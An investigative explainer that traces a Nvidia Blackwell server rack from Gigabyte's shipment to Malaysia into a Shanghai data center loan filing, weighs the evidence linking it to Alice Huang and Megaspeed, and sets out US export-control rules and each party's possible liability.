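Malaysian export records may fill part of the gap. On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits and at least 30 days' notice for exports of high-performance American AI chips, according to Taipei Times (2025). Gigabyte shipped the rack months later, so anyone who lawfully exported it from Malaysia should have notified the ministry first. A permit would lead investigators to the exporter and the declared destination. If there is no permit, the rack left illegally, never entered Malaysia, or is still there.

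Malaysia may also have a record of the rack's arrival. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). He said the Americans wanted to ensure that servers reached their stated destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship". It is unclear how much of this monitoring was in place by the end of the year. No Malaysian official appears to have commented publicly on the Shanghai rack.

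White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told CNN on November 29 that controls would have to tighten if even a few of the newest chips had reached the wrong hands, but he did not confirm that they had. Voltgrid News found no comment from Nvidia or the Commerce Department on Gigabyte's account.

Gigabyte said on November 30 that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors and investigators had contacted it, and that it would cooperate with the authorities if new evidence emerged. That was the first working day after Bloomberg's story, so the lack of contact doesn't mean much. Taiwan has investigated similar shipments before, and not always in public. In *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), a letter to customers dated July 1, the American server maker Supermicro wrote that it had been giving information for several months to Taiwanese authorities investigating shipments of its products. It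 said the authorities had confirmed that it was not a target. The press had reported on that investigation only in the previous few days.

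## Checking what else the site holds

The rack that Shanghai Shuoyao pledged could be the only restricted machine at the Yangtze River Delta Project or one of many. The loan registry isn't enough to tell which, because it leaves out whatever companies bought without borrowing. But it contains other filings for the same site, which cover far more hardware than the two Blackwell machines. The largest filings don't make clear which chips the servers contain, so an outsider has to infer the type from details such as speed, price and network cards.

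### The size of the site

The Yangtze River Delta Project is a data center complex in Songjiang, a district in southwest Shanghai. Companies and newspapers use several names for it, including "Yangtze River Delta AI supercomputing center". Huanqiu's *腾讯5000亿加码新基建,华东重镇布局已开始*, a report on the June 2020 groundbreaking ceremony, put the investment at more than 45 billion yuan and the park's area at 236 mu, about 16 hectares. It presented the complex as belonging to the technology company Tencent, but Tencent says it never owned or operated the site.

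According to the Reuters investigation in The Korea Times, the developer is Century Huatong, a gaming company, and the cost is $6.3 billion. That is roughly 45 billion yuan, so the figure is probably the original budget rather than actual spending.

By May 2023, four buildings were complete and at least 10,000 servers were running, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Takes Steps Toward China's Biggest Data Center* (2023). Wang Zhixin, deputy director of the site's operator, said the number of servers should eventually reach 800,000. Many of them may have no AI chips, since Wang also described ordinary cloud services such as instant messaging and medical insurance payments.

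Two Blackwell machines are a tiny part of a site with 10,000 servers, but a GB300 NVL72 rack is hard to fit into an ordinary data center. A list of proposed data centers from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) includes several with 3,000 standard racks and a design power of 18 megawatts, or 6 kilowatts per rack. One GB300 rack draws about 153 kilowatts, roughly 25 times as much. A room designed for 6-kilowatt racks would need new power lines and liquid cooling before it could run one.

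An operator who paid for that work would have good reason to install more than one rack, but one rack is also useful by itself. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on AI hardware, considers the GB300's chip clearly optimized for inference, which means running finished models. Inference generally needs far fewer chips than training a leading model. One rack is therefore only weak evidence of others.

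### What Reuters found

Reuters searched the registry and found that companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates had raised money against up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million. The filings also listed $31 million in networking equipment.

| Filing | Hardware | Sum | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leases to Century Litong, May to December 2024 | Up to 512 servers | Declared value of 1.42 billion yuan (about $200 million) | Shanghai site, for four of the five leases |
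| Separate inventory | More than 10,000 ConnectX-7 network cards and 730 BlueField-3 units | Not given separately | Shanghai site |
| Loan to Wuhu Century Longteng, April 2026 | 252 AI computing modules | Loan of $70 million | Not disclosed |

Reuters found no proof in these records that any of the servers contained chips banned from export to China. The records also do not show when or how the equipment entered the country. Century Litong, the company that leased the servers, is a "preferred cloud partner" of Nvidia, so it may well have had lawful ways to buy Nvidia hardware. Neither Nvidia nor Century Litong responded to Reuters.

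The $270 million total appears to add a declared value to a loan amount. Century Litong's servers have a declared value of about $200 million, and the other $70 million equals the size of the Wuhu loan. Banks usually lend less than their collateral is worth, so the 252 modules could be worth more than $70 million.

The modules probably don't belong in a count for the Shanghai site. Wuhu is about 300 kilometers inland, and the companies in this network developed another large data center there, according to China Money Network. Reuters did not explain what a "module" is. The loan comes to about $278,000 per module, which is far too much for a single chip but reasonable for a server with eight.

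The count of 512 servers may be too high, because two deals that Reuters described in more detail could involve the same batch. In one, a filing valued 128 servers at the Shanghai site at up to $450,000 each, or $57.6 million at most. In the other, an arm of AVIC, a Chinese state-backed aviation and defense group, financed 128 servers worth $57 million and leased them to Century Litong. Reuters treats these as separate transactions, and Century Litong may have acquired two batches of one model. But $57.6 million is a maximum, so the servers in the first deal could also be the ones worth $57 million in the second.

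### Identifying a chip from its speed

The filing for the 128 servers at the Shanghai site contains enough detail to narrow down the chips. Each server has eight graphics processors, 1,024 in total, and the filing gives their computing power as "989 PFLOPs" (petaflops). Reuters did not identify the model. The identification below is an inference from the filing's numbers and published specifications, and no news organization has confirmed it.

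Dividing 989 petaflops by 1,024 chips gives about 0.97 petaflops per chip. The filing does not give a precision, so the natural first comparison is 16-bit speed, a common measure for chips that train AI models. The table uses Nvidia's published figures for the version of each chip used in eight-chip servers, without the speedup from skipping zeros. The figure for Huawei's Ascend chip comes from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which puts a 384-chip system at 300 petaflops.

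| Chip | 16-bit petaflops per chip | Total for 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.148 | 152 |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.78 | 800 |
| H800 | 0.989 | 1,013 |
| H100 | 0.989 | 1,013 |
| H200 | 0.989 | 1,013 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25 | 2,304 |

The result is within about 2% of the speed of the H800, H100 and H200, all Hopper chips. It is less than half the speed of the B200 and more than six times that of the H20, the much weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia later designed for China.

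The digits 989 are even better evidence than the division. Nvidia lists the 16-bit speed of one H100 as 989 teraflops, or 0.989 petaflops. Whoever wrote the filing may have rounded 1,024 chips to 1,000 before multiplying, which gives 989 petaflops. Or they may have copied the speed of a single chip and written the wrong unit. The division would then be meaningless, but the number would still come from the same three chips.

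Assuming another precision doesn't produce a better candidate. The H20 reaches only 0.296 petaflops at eight bits. The A100, from the generation before Hopper, reaches 0.312 petaflops at 16 bits, or 0.624 if skipped zeros are counted.

The arithmetic can't distinguish between the three Hopper chips, which were subject to different export rules. The first US restrictions, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 at 16 bits but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Chinese companies could buy it without a US license until the US government tightened the rules in late 2023. The H100 and H200 were restricted throughout Century Litong's leases.

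The lease dates don't rule out the H800, although all five leases came after the rules changed. A company can buy servers one year and use them to raise money the next. A 2023 disclosure by Century Litong's parent, Lettall, named the Shanghai center as a location for its server-rental business, so some machines may have been there before the ban. Century Litong could also have bought H800s in 2024 from someone in China who already had them.

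H800 servers do appear in this kind of record. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese government filings linked Dell servers with H800 chips to a company in Shanghai. Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, had previously bought the servers. Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai company got them or whether Alice Huang was involved.

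### Which details would identify the chips

The declared price does little to show which Hopper chip the servers contain. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes tax invoices for about 300 servers that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. Those servers averaged about $300,000 each, compared with up to $450,000 in the Century Litong filing. A better chip could explain the gap, but so could shortages, extra equipment or a high valuation.

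Memory would be more useful. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, and an H100 or H800 has 80. A server with eight H200s therefore has about 1,130 gigabytes of chip memory, compared with 640 for a server with eight H100s or H800s. The speed of the connections between the chips would then distinguish the H100 from the H800. Either detail might appear in a purchase contract or an invoice, even if a lender had no reason to copy it into the registry.

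A server's model number can also narrow down which chips it might contain. The Sharetronic invoices listed 276 Super Micro servers of one model and 32 from Dell. Bloomberg could not tell exactly which chips were inside, but it could say that every possible chip was under US export controls at the time. The speed calculation for Century Litong is less conclusive, because the remaining candidates include a chip that China could once buy freely.

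A record that names the chip is the best evidence. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from the American research organization C4ADS, lists a contract in which a Chinese state-owned telecommunications institute ordered four A100s by name. Shanghai Kezhan's filing also names its hardware, listing 32 H200 servers and one GB200, so it is better evidence of the chip type than the much larger Century Litong filing, although it too depends on the company's own description.

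### What the network cards add

A large AI model usually runs on many servers at once, and they need fast connections to exchange results. ConnectX-7 is an Nvidia network card for this purpose. BlueField-3 is a related card with its own processor, which takes over networking and storage work from the server.

A Hopper server usually has eight AI chips, each with its own ConnectX-7 card. Nvidia's own version, the DGX H100, has ten cards, including some for storage and management. At eight to ten cards per server, 10,000 cards would be enough for 1,000 to 1,250 servers, about twice as many as in all five Century Litong leases combined. This suggests that the site has, or was at some point expected to have, many more AI servers than the filings list.

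The BlueField-3 units give a smaller estimate. Servers often have one or two each, so 730 units would equip 365 to 730 servers. Operators also use ConnectX-7 cards in storage machines and keep spares, and some of the cards may never have been unpacked. The inventory is good evidence of a large AI installation, but it doesn't give a reliable count of the servers.

It is even less informative about Blackwell. The GB300 NVL72 uses a newer card, the ConnectX-8, so the 10,000 older cards are no evidence of more racks like Shuoyao's. The GB200 can use the ConnectX-7, but so can Hopper servers and many machines with no AI chips.

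The cards alone don't show a violation either. C4ADS notes that networking hardware is subject to US export controls, in an entry about a Peking University purchase that included an Nvidia Quantum-2 switch. But hardware can be subject to those controls without every sale to China needing a license, and the entry isn't about these cards.

Shuoyao's rack therefore seems to be in a building with a large stock of older Nvidia hardware, quite possibly thousands of Hopper chips. If each of the 512 leased servers holds eight Hopper chips, there are 4,096 in total. The rack does about as many 16-bit calculations a second as 182 Hopper chips, or 23 servers, so it would add about 4% to the leased servers' combined speed. None of the Reuters records points to Blackwell machines beyond the two that Bloomberg identified.

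### The argument from electricity

Bloomberg also argued that the site's planned computing power per unit of electricity would be very hard to reach with chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. If so, the planners were probably counting on foreign hardware.

The argument depends on the ratio of a data center's planned speed in petaflops to its planned power in kilowatts, which shows how efficient the chips must be. A builder can match any total speed by installing more chips of a weaker type, but then the site needs more electricity. The number of chips doesn't change the ratio.

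According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does 300 petaflops at 16 bits, against 180 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, but needs 4.1 times the power. With the same power as Nvidia's system, it would do about 73 petaflops, so Nvidia's is about two and a half times as efficient.

The ratio must be in kilowatts to compare these systems with a building plan. Lockwood puts the GB200's chips at 1,200 watts each, 200 watts less than the GB300's, so a GB200 rack should draw about 138 kilowatts if everything else is equal. Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for the eight-chip DGX H100.

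| System | 16-bit petaflops | Estimated kilowatts | Petaflops per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 180 | 138 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 180 | 153 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia DGX H100 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 300 | 566 | 0.5 |

Bloomberg's argument is sound up to a point, because all three Nvidia systems beat Huawei's by a good margin, but Hopper beats it too. The CloudMatrix could not meet a plan that called for 0.7 petaflops per kilowatt, while servers with H100s, or with H800s bought lawfully in 2023, could meet it easily. Only a plan well above 0.8 would suggest Blackwell. The H20 would fall short, since the chip alone draws 400 watts for 0.148 petaflops, which is less than 0.4 petaflops per kilowatt before counting the rest of the server.

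A plan that counts eight-bit operations could make a Huawei site look as efficient as a Hopper site whose plan counts 16-bit ones, because many chips do about twice as many calculations a second at eight bits as at 16. The electricity figure may cover only the racks, as in the Shanghai commission's list, or the cooling as well. The CloudMatrix may also understate Huawei's efficiency, because linking 384 chips into one system takes a lot of power, and a smaller system might do somewhat better.

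A plan can also be based on chips that don't exist yet. Epoch AI describes a Huawei roadmap for chips with more computing power, and Nvidia claims its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Someone planning several years ahead could reasonably have counted on progress at either company.

A poor ratio also wouldn't stop anyone from building a large site with Chinese chips. Huawei has one in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that runs on its Ascend chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, in the United States. If the planners in Shanghai could not get Nvidia chips, they could still fill the halls with Huawei's and accept a lower speed or a higher electricity bill.

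A construction plan records what a developer intended, and other companies may later install machines that the developer doesn't own. This site's plans have been a poor guide to what it contained. Huanqiu reported in 2020 that the site would start operating at the end of 2021 and would be among the three largest in the country. By Wang's count, a little over 1% of the planned 800,000 servers were running in May 2023.

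## Testing the link to Alice Huang and Megaspeed

The headlines link Alice Huang to a data center, which can have many tenants. The tenant that pledged the rack is Shanghai Shuoyao. Linking Huang to the rack itself would require evidence that she, her family or Megaspeed bought it, moved it or controlled Shuoyao. Most of the published evidence instead concerns past shareholdings, company posts, a marriage and a picture that Megaspeed showed to investors.

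The table grades each tie separately. A tie is "documented" if reporters cite a corporate or government record of it, "acknowledged" if the company involved has confirmed it, and "reported" if the only public source is a news organization's account.

| Claim | Kind of tie | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang founded Megaspeed and used to control it | Ownership, management | Reported |
| The site's developer has a stake in the company that Megaspeed came from | Investment | Documented |
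| Her husband, Kang Wei, ran a company that the developer now owns | Family, management | Documented for 2022 |
| Kang is president of the data center | Family, management | Reported |
| Kang and her sister, Huang Yu, had an interest in the company Kang ran | Family, investment | Documented, but in the past |
| Shuoyao provides services to Megaspeed | Business dealings | Acknowledged by Shuoyao |
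| Megaspeed used a picture of the site to describe its largest data center | Marketing | Reported |
| Alice Huang or Megaspeed bought or shipped the rack | Direct involvement | No public evidence |

### How Megaspeed began

Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, began her career at Hexi Investment, a Shanghai private equity firm that Kang founded. According to *Alice Huang's Rise* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a profile in the newsletter China Tech Bite, Kang had been a prominent stock market strategist and became general manager of a fund company at 33. Hexi first traded shares, then moved into buying control of listed companies, gaming mergers, data centers and finally overseas computing power. The companies in its deals included Century Huatong, which developed the Shanghai site, and the video game maker 7Road.

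China Money Network, summarizing the Reuters investigation, reports that 7Road's former overseas subsidiary took the name Megaspeed in 2023. Bloomberg says Alice Huang founded Megaspeed that year. Both accounts can be true if she took over an existing company and changed its business.

This affects the meaning of the claim that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation. Nvidia may have had some years of accounts to check if the four days run from the change of name, but it had almost nothing to check if they run from the founding of a new company. The second possibility is more embarrassing for Nvidia, but neither helps to trace the rack, which Gigabyte sold to a Malaysian customer that nobody has publicly identified.

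Free Malaysia Today calls Megaspeed a neocloud, a company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power. C4ADS (2026) puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. A single GB300 rack, at the reported price of about $4 million, would be less than a thousandth of that. Even if investigators proved that the Shanghai rack had once been Megaspeed's, they would learn very little about what happened to the rest of the hardware.

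Century Huatong, the developer of the Shanghai site, holds an interest in Megaspeed's former parent, 7Road. It also owns 70% of another company where Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, was once a director. These links are good evidence that Century Huatong and Huang belonged to the same business circle, but poor evidence of common ownership, because 7Road is no longer Megaspeed's parent.

Chains of shareholdings can also connect almost anyone. Tencent owns about 10% of Century Huatong, so the same steps would "link" Tencent to Megaspeed. A Tencent spokesperson told Reuters that the company has never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries, according to The Korea Times, and nothing in the records Reuters described contradicts this.

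It is less clear who owns Megaspeed now. C4ADS, which studied the corporate data, says only that the company's web of ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, reported for TIME that corporate records connect the company to historical Chinese state investment, but a past state investor need not have any say in the company today.

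Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025. If so, she had been gone for several months when Gigabyte shipped the rack, and for more than a year when Shuoyao pledged it. One November 2026 article in China Money Network still calls her a senior Megaspeed executive, but it offers no evidence that she stayed on and may be out of date. A more serious gap in the company's account is that she could have left her job and kept her shares. A dated share register would show whether she kept them. Reuters could not reach her, her sister or Kang for comment.

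### Kang Wei, Huang Yu and the data center

The strongest tie between Alice Huang and the building is through Kang. A 2022 Chinese government announcement named him as executive director of Shanghai Century Longteng, which Century Huatong now wholly owns. Faisal adds that Bloomberg found Kang listed as president of the facility.

News organizations differ in how confidently they describe the marriage. Reuters calls Kang her husband without qualification, as does the Wall Street Journal in a story carried by Hindustan Times, *Alice Huang’s Husband Built a Data-Center Empire Backed by the Chinese State* (2026). The New York Times reported that people often introduced him as her husband, according to Faisal, and Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang's Husband Built A State-Backed Data-Centre Network In China* calls him her "reported husband". The difference affects only the family tie, because Kang's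 posts are the same whether or not the two are married.

Some secondary accounts of the Bloomberg story link Kang, Alice Huang's husband, and the companies that invested alongside him to Shanghai Kezhan, the company that listed the GB200 server, while others link them to the data center project. The second version is almost certainly right, and the claim that Kang runs the company with the GB200 server is almost certainly wrong. Faisal names the facility, and records that Reuters found independently also connect Kang to the developer's side. He ran Century Longteng, and an investment company associated with him and Huang Yu held shares in it. Kezhan has a parent company in Tokyo, and Reuters did not include Kezhan among the companies it connected to the family.

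A president of the facility would be in a position to know something about the rack. A tenant can hardly install a machine with such heavy power and cooling needs without the building's engineers, so whoever operated the site should have known that Shuoyao was bringing in something unusual. But the president would not necessarily have known the rack's model, let alone how it had entered China, because landlords don't normally ask tenants for the export history of their computers.

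The family's holdings are weaker evidence than Kang's posts because most of them seem to have ended before the equipment filings. Century Longteng set up Century Litong, the company behind the 512 leased servers, as a subsidiary in 2023. The manufacturer Lettall invested that year and owned all of Century Litong by mid-2024, while the leases ran from May to December 2024. So for at least the later leases, the servers were with a company that was no longer connected to Alice Huang's family.

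Huang Yu similarly controlled Wuhu Century Longteng through investment vehicles until early 2026, before the company pledged its 252 computing modules in April. Both companies can fairly be called "linked" to the family because its members helped build the business. The records do not support the claim that the family owned the servers when the lenders registered them, though readers could easily take "linked" to mean that.

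Press accounts of Kang's wider business also need some care. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Husband Built $9 Billion AI Network With China's Help* relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that proposed investments linked to his enterprises exceeded $9 billion between 2021 and 2024, but the headline replaces "proposed" with "built". Chinese data center projects often spend far less than the announced amount, and the Shanghai site had only a small fraction of its planned servers installed by 2023.

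State support for these projects is better established. A Shanghai state-backed fund held shares in Century Longteng alongside the family's investment company. But local governments across China invest in data centers for jobs and tax revenue as well as national strategy, so a state shareholder does not by itself suggest that officials knew about any restricted hardware.

Tencent's connection to the site is looser than early reports suggested. In 2020 it announced a strategic partnership with Songjiang district to develop the center. Its spokesperson now says that Tencent never owned or operated the project, that others used its name and trademarks without authorization, and that it invested in Century Huatong for the games. This doesn't rule out that Tencent has rented space there, since the spokesperson also said that the company uses outside data center providers. Reuters found no evidence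 that Tencent had bought, rented or run the servers in the filings.

### Shuoyao's work for Megaspeed

Shuoyao is the more important link because it is the company that had the rack to pledge. A Thai version of the Bloomberg story, published by bangkokbiznews (2026), describes a considerable overlap between Shuoyao and Megaspeed. Shuoyao had not answered any of Bloomberg's questions over the previous year. In November 2026, it confirmed in a rare public statement that it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and described the relationship as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", in the translation Stan gives.

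This is the only tie in the table that a company has confirmed against its own interest. Shuoyao had nothing obvious to gain from admitting that it worked for Megaspeed, which Washington was already investigating, so the admission is credible. Its claim that the relationship goes no further is less credible, because any company in its position would want to say that.

"Overlap" could mean that two companies have the same owner, who could decide what both of them buy. It could also mean that they share a few employees, an office or a customer, which is common among companies in one trade and would prove much less. Faisal reports that Shuoyao has the same parent as Shanghai Longjie, the company that pledged servers with Hopper chips to the same bank, so Shuoyao belongs to some larger group. If that parent's shareholders included Alice Huang, her relatives or Megaspeed, the case for a direct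 link would be far stronger. Chinese companies have to register their shareholders, so reporters can look up at least the first few layers of ownership.

The arrangement could easily have an innocent purpose. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, describes Megaspeed as one of many Southeast Asian companies that let Chinese customers use their computers remotely. A Singapore company with customers in China might well want a contractor in Shanghai to find clients, answer their technical questions or manage their network connections. That work doesn't require anyone to move chips into China or the contractor to own a $4 million rack, so the contract would not explain why Shuoyao had one.

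Neither company has published the contract between them, which would be more useful than either side's description of it because it should specify what Shuoyao was paid for. Payments for sales or support would fit Shuoyao's account, but payments for housing or running servers in Shanghai would raise the question of whose servers they were.

Malaysia is another apparent connection, because Gigabyte shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer and Megaspeed operates there through a unit called Speedmatrix. People familiar with the matter said Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts of capacity from the data center company DayOne. That is enough to power more than a hundred GB300 racks, so Megaspeed might have wanted to test one in late 2025.

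A shared country is weak evidence of a link, because there are other companies in the region. Gigabyte also says it found no Chinese capital behind its customer. That would be surprising if the customer were Megaspeed, given what C4ADS and TIME have reported, although Gigabyte's checks at the time may not have gone deep enough to find it. Gigabyte could settle the question by naming the customer.

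DayOne is now ending its contracts with Speedmatrix. The US blacklisting in November 2026 is reason enough, since DayOne depends on American hardware, wants to sell shares to the public, and has little to gain from keeping a blacklisted tenant. The decision therefore need not mean that DayOne has learned something about Speedmatrix.

### The picture shown to investors

In 2024 Megaspeed used a computer-generated image of the Yangtze River Delta Project to describe its largest data center to investors. It told them the facility was in a particular area of a country it did not name, according to bangkokbiznews.

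Of all the published evidence, this comes closest to Megaspeed claiming the site as its own. There are several possible explanations:

- Megaspeed really did have capacity in Shanghai, or expected to, and preferred not to tell investors that its largest data center was in China.
- Megaspeed had no capacity there and borrowed an impressive picture from people it knew. Kang's position at the site would have made one easy to get.
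- Megaspeed planned to build something similar elsewhere and reused the design.

The first would be the most serious, because a company that bought restricted Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia would have had a data center in a country where it could not freely send them. Even then, the data center might have held only Chinese chips or lawfully imported Nvidia chips. The second would be a problem for Megaspeed's investors but of almost no use to export investigators.

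The use of a rendering slightly favors the second and third explanations. Four buildings at the Shanghai site were finished by May 2023, so a company with its own machines there in 2024 could have taken photographs. But companies often prefer renderings in investor presentations because they can show the whole complex as if it were finished.

The rest of the presentation would be a better guide to which site Megaspeed was describing. Investors asked to value a data center usually want to know how much power it has, who owns the land and how long the lease runs. If those details match a building in Songjiang, Megaspeed was describing the Shanghai site, but if they match one in Malaysia, only the picture was wrong. Either way, investors did not get an accurate idea of what the image showed unless Megaspeed explained it separately.

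The picture also predates the rack by at least a year. Gigabyte did not ship the GB300 until the end of 2025, so the presentation can't have described it. The picture is evidence about Megaspeed's relationship with the site and a reason to ask what Megaspeed had there, but it does not help establish who brought the rack to Shanghai.

### What Megaspeed and Nvidia deny

Bloomberg had raised the possibility of smuggling well before it found the Shanghai rack. Megaspeed responded to an earlier article in a statement dated December 23, 2025, and was still relying on that statement in November 2026. In it, the company accused Bloomberg of "misleading information and incorrect insinuations", said there was no evidence that it had broken export rules, and did not rule out suing. China Money Network reports that Megaspeed based its denial on six months of inspections by US and Malaysian officials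 and by Nvidia. Nvidia has said that the diversion claims against Megaspeed were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

Both statements concern 2025, and the rack did not leave Gigabyte until the end of that year. An inspection that finished by December 23 could not have ruled out what happened to the rack afterwards. A visit to Megaspeed's data centers also would not have found a rack that belonged to someone else. The denials could therefore be accurate about the earlier allegations but irrelevant to the Shanghai data center.

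These statements are not neutral evidence on the earlier allegations either, because Megaspeed was defending itself and Nvidia was speaking about its largest customer in Southeast Asia. US officials evidently did not consider the matter closed, since the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026 and the Justice Department is still investigating.

Bloomberg is reported to have found no evidence that Megaspeed directly diverted hardware to the Shanghai site. That doesn't rule out an indirect route, in which Megaspeed sold equipment to another company that then sent it on, but Bloomberg has not shown that this happened. Shuoyao could also have bought the rack from a dealer who had never dealt with Megaspeed, since Shenzhen traders were offering Blackwell servers to almost anyone who could pay.

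Coverage up to December 3, 2026 reports investigations and a blacklisting, but no criminal charges against Alice Huang, Kang Wei, Huang Yu, Megaspeed, Shuoyao or Kezhan.

### The espionage allegation

A rack in a Shanghai loan filing, which would normally interest mainly export lawyers, became world news because of Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned to the job 11 days later.

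On October 29 the New York Times published the first account of the suspicion in US intelligence agencies that Alice Huang was an informant for the Chinese government. China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears. Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), and Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that anyone compromised its secrets or national security. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said she was not investigated over alleged ties to China, so its statement does not settle whether the suspicion is correct. The US agencies have not published their evidence, and Free Press Journal describes the claims as unproven.

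Tracing the rack can't confirm or refute the intelligence agencies' suspicion that Huang passed information to Beijing. She could have been an informant even if Shuoyao bought the rack from an ordinary smuggler. Proof that she was an informant would not show who bought a Gigabyte rack in Malaysia, so the suspicion should not make anyone more confident about where the rack is or how it got there.

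## Deciding whether a law was broken, and by whom

No government has publicly accused anyone of moving the rack to Shanghai. If the loan filing gives its true location, somebody very probably broke US export rules, since the rack needed a license to enter China and the US government does not grant them for Blackwell chips. It is much harder to say who, because a company's sale can be lawful even when it is part of someone else's crime.

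### What makes a shipment illegal

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations. A company breaks them if it moves a controlled item in a way that requires a license and has neither a license nor an exception.

BIS scores AI chips by "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations a chip does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Chips that score 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled class, along with computers that contain them. A Blackwell Ultra chip does 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, so it scores 60,000. An H100 scores about 15,800, which is also well above the threshold.

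The rules cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers to a new user or use. A dealer in Shenzhen therefore needs a US license to sell a rack to a company in Shanghai, even if someone else smuggled it into China.

BIS keeps individual license decisions confidential, but stated US policy makes it safe to infer that the Shanghai rack had no license. The main license exception for AI chips excludes data-center products this powerful.

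BIS can fine a company that broke the rules by honest mistake. The fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, or about $8 million for a $4 million rack. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove willfulness, meaning roughly that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A convicted individual can face up to 20 years in prison.

A separate rule, General Prohibition Ten, covers even people who never shipped anything. It forbids them to buy, sell, store, use, transport or finance a controlled item if they know that someone has broken the export rules with it, or is about to. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts, for example when a buyer takes care not to ask where a rack came from.

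### How US law follows a Taiwanese rack

Gigabyte is a Taiwanese company, and Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so the rack may never have been in the United States. American rules still apply to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with particular American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on American equipment. Every factory that can make chips like Nvidia's depends on such equipment.

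The rule has covered advanced chips bound for China since October 2022. Washington extended it to the whole world in January 2025 as part of a larger package, the AI Diffusion Rule, but announced four months later that it would not enforce the package. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes uncertainty since then about which parts still applied. BIS has now formally kept the worldwide reach. The uncertainty could matter for Gigabyte's shipment to Malaysia, but not for anyone who sent the rack on to China.

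Prosecutors have an easier time with American-built machines. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those servers were assembled in the United States, so American law applied without a special rule.

Whether the United States can bring a defendant to court depends partly on where the defendant is. It has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore and Japan but none with China or Taiwan. Its main practical options against a company in Shanghai are blacklisting and the threat of arrest abroad.

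### Liability, company by company

| Party | Known | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabyte | By its own account, shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 | Who ultimately owned the customer; any warning signs |
| Malaysian customer | According to Gigabyte, promised in writing not to divert the hardware | Whether it received the rack, and who got it next |
| Later sellers and shippers | Nothing | Names, dates and route |
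| Shanghai Shuoyao | Pledged the rack for a loan | Who sold it the rack, where and when |
| Shanghai Kezhan | Listed a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers | Whether it had the GB200 server, and how the machines arrived |
| Kezhan's parent in Tokyo | Controls Kezhan | Any part in the purchase; its own ultimate owner |
| The two lenders | Financed equipment that the documents described as Nvidia's | What they asked about its origin |
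| Nvidia | Designed the chips and supplies Gigabyte | What it knew about Gigabyte's customer |

Gigabyte's shipment was lawful under US rules if its account is complete. At the time, a sale in Malaysia needed an American license mainly if the buyer was Chinese or had a Chinese parent company, so any case against Gigabyte would center on its check of the buyer's ownership. If that check missed a Chinese parent, BIS could fine Gigabyte even though it had been deceived.

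For a criminal case, prosecutors would need evidence that Gigabyte knew where the rack was going or chose not to find out. The warning signs listed in BIS guidance from May 2025 include a customer whose data center lacks the power or cooling for the equipment. Gigabyte could help its case by showing that it asked where the customer would run a liquid-cooled rack.

TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that shipping records reviewed by Reuters also list Gigabyte's Giga Computing unit among the suppliers of Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026. Those sales went to a different country and are not evidence about the rack, but they would also have needed licenses if Megaspeed turned out to have a Chinese parent.

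The Malaysian customer could have broken its promise to Gigabyte without breaking US law. If it had no reason to expect a diversion and sold the rack to another company in Malaysia that had no Chinese parent, it needed no US license at the time. Gigabyte could sue it, but BIS would have little basis for a case. If the customer itself sent the rack to China, the violation would be clear, and the written promise would become evidence against it, because it could hardly claim ignorance of the rule.

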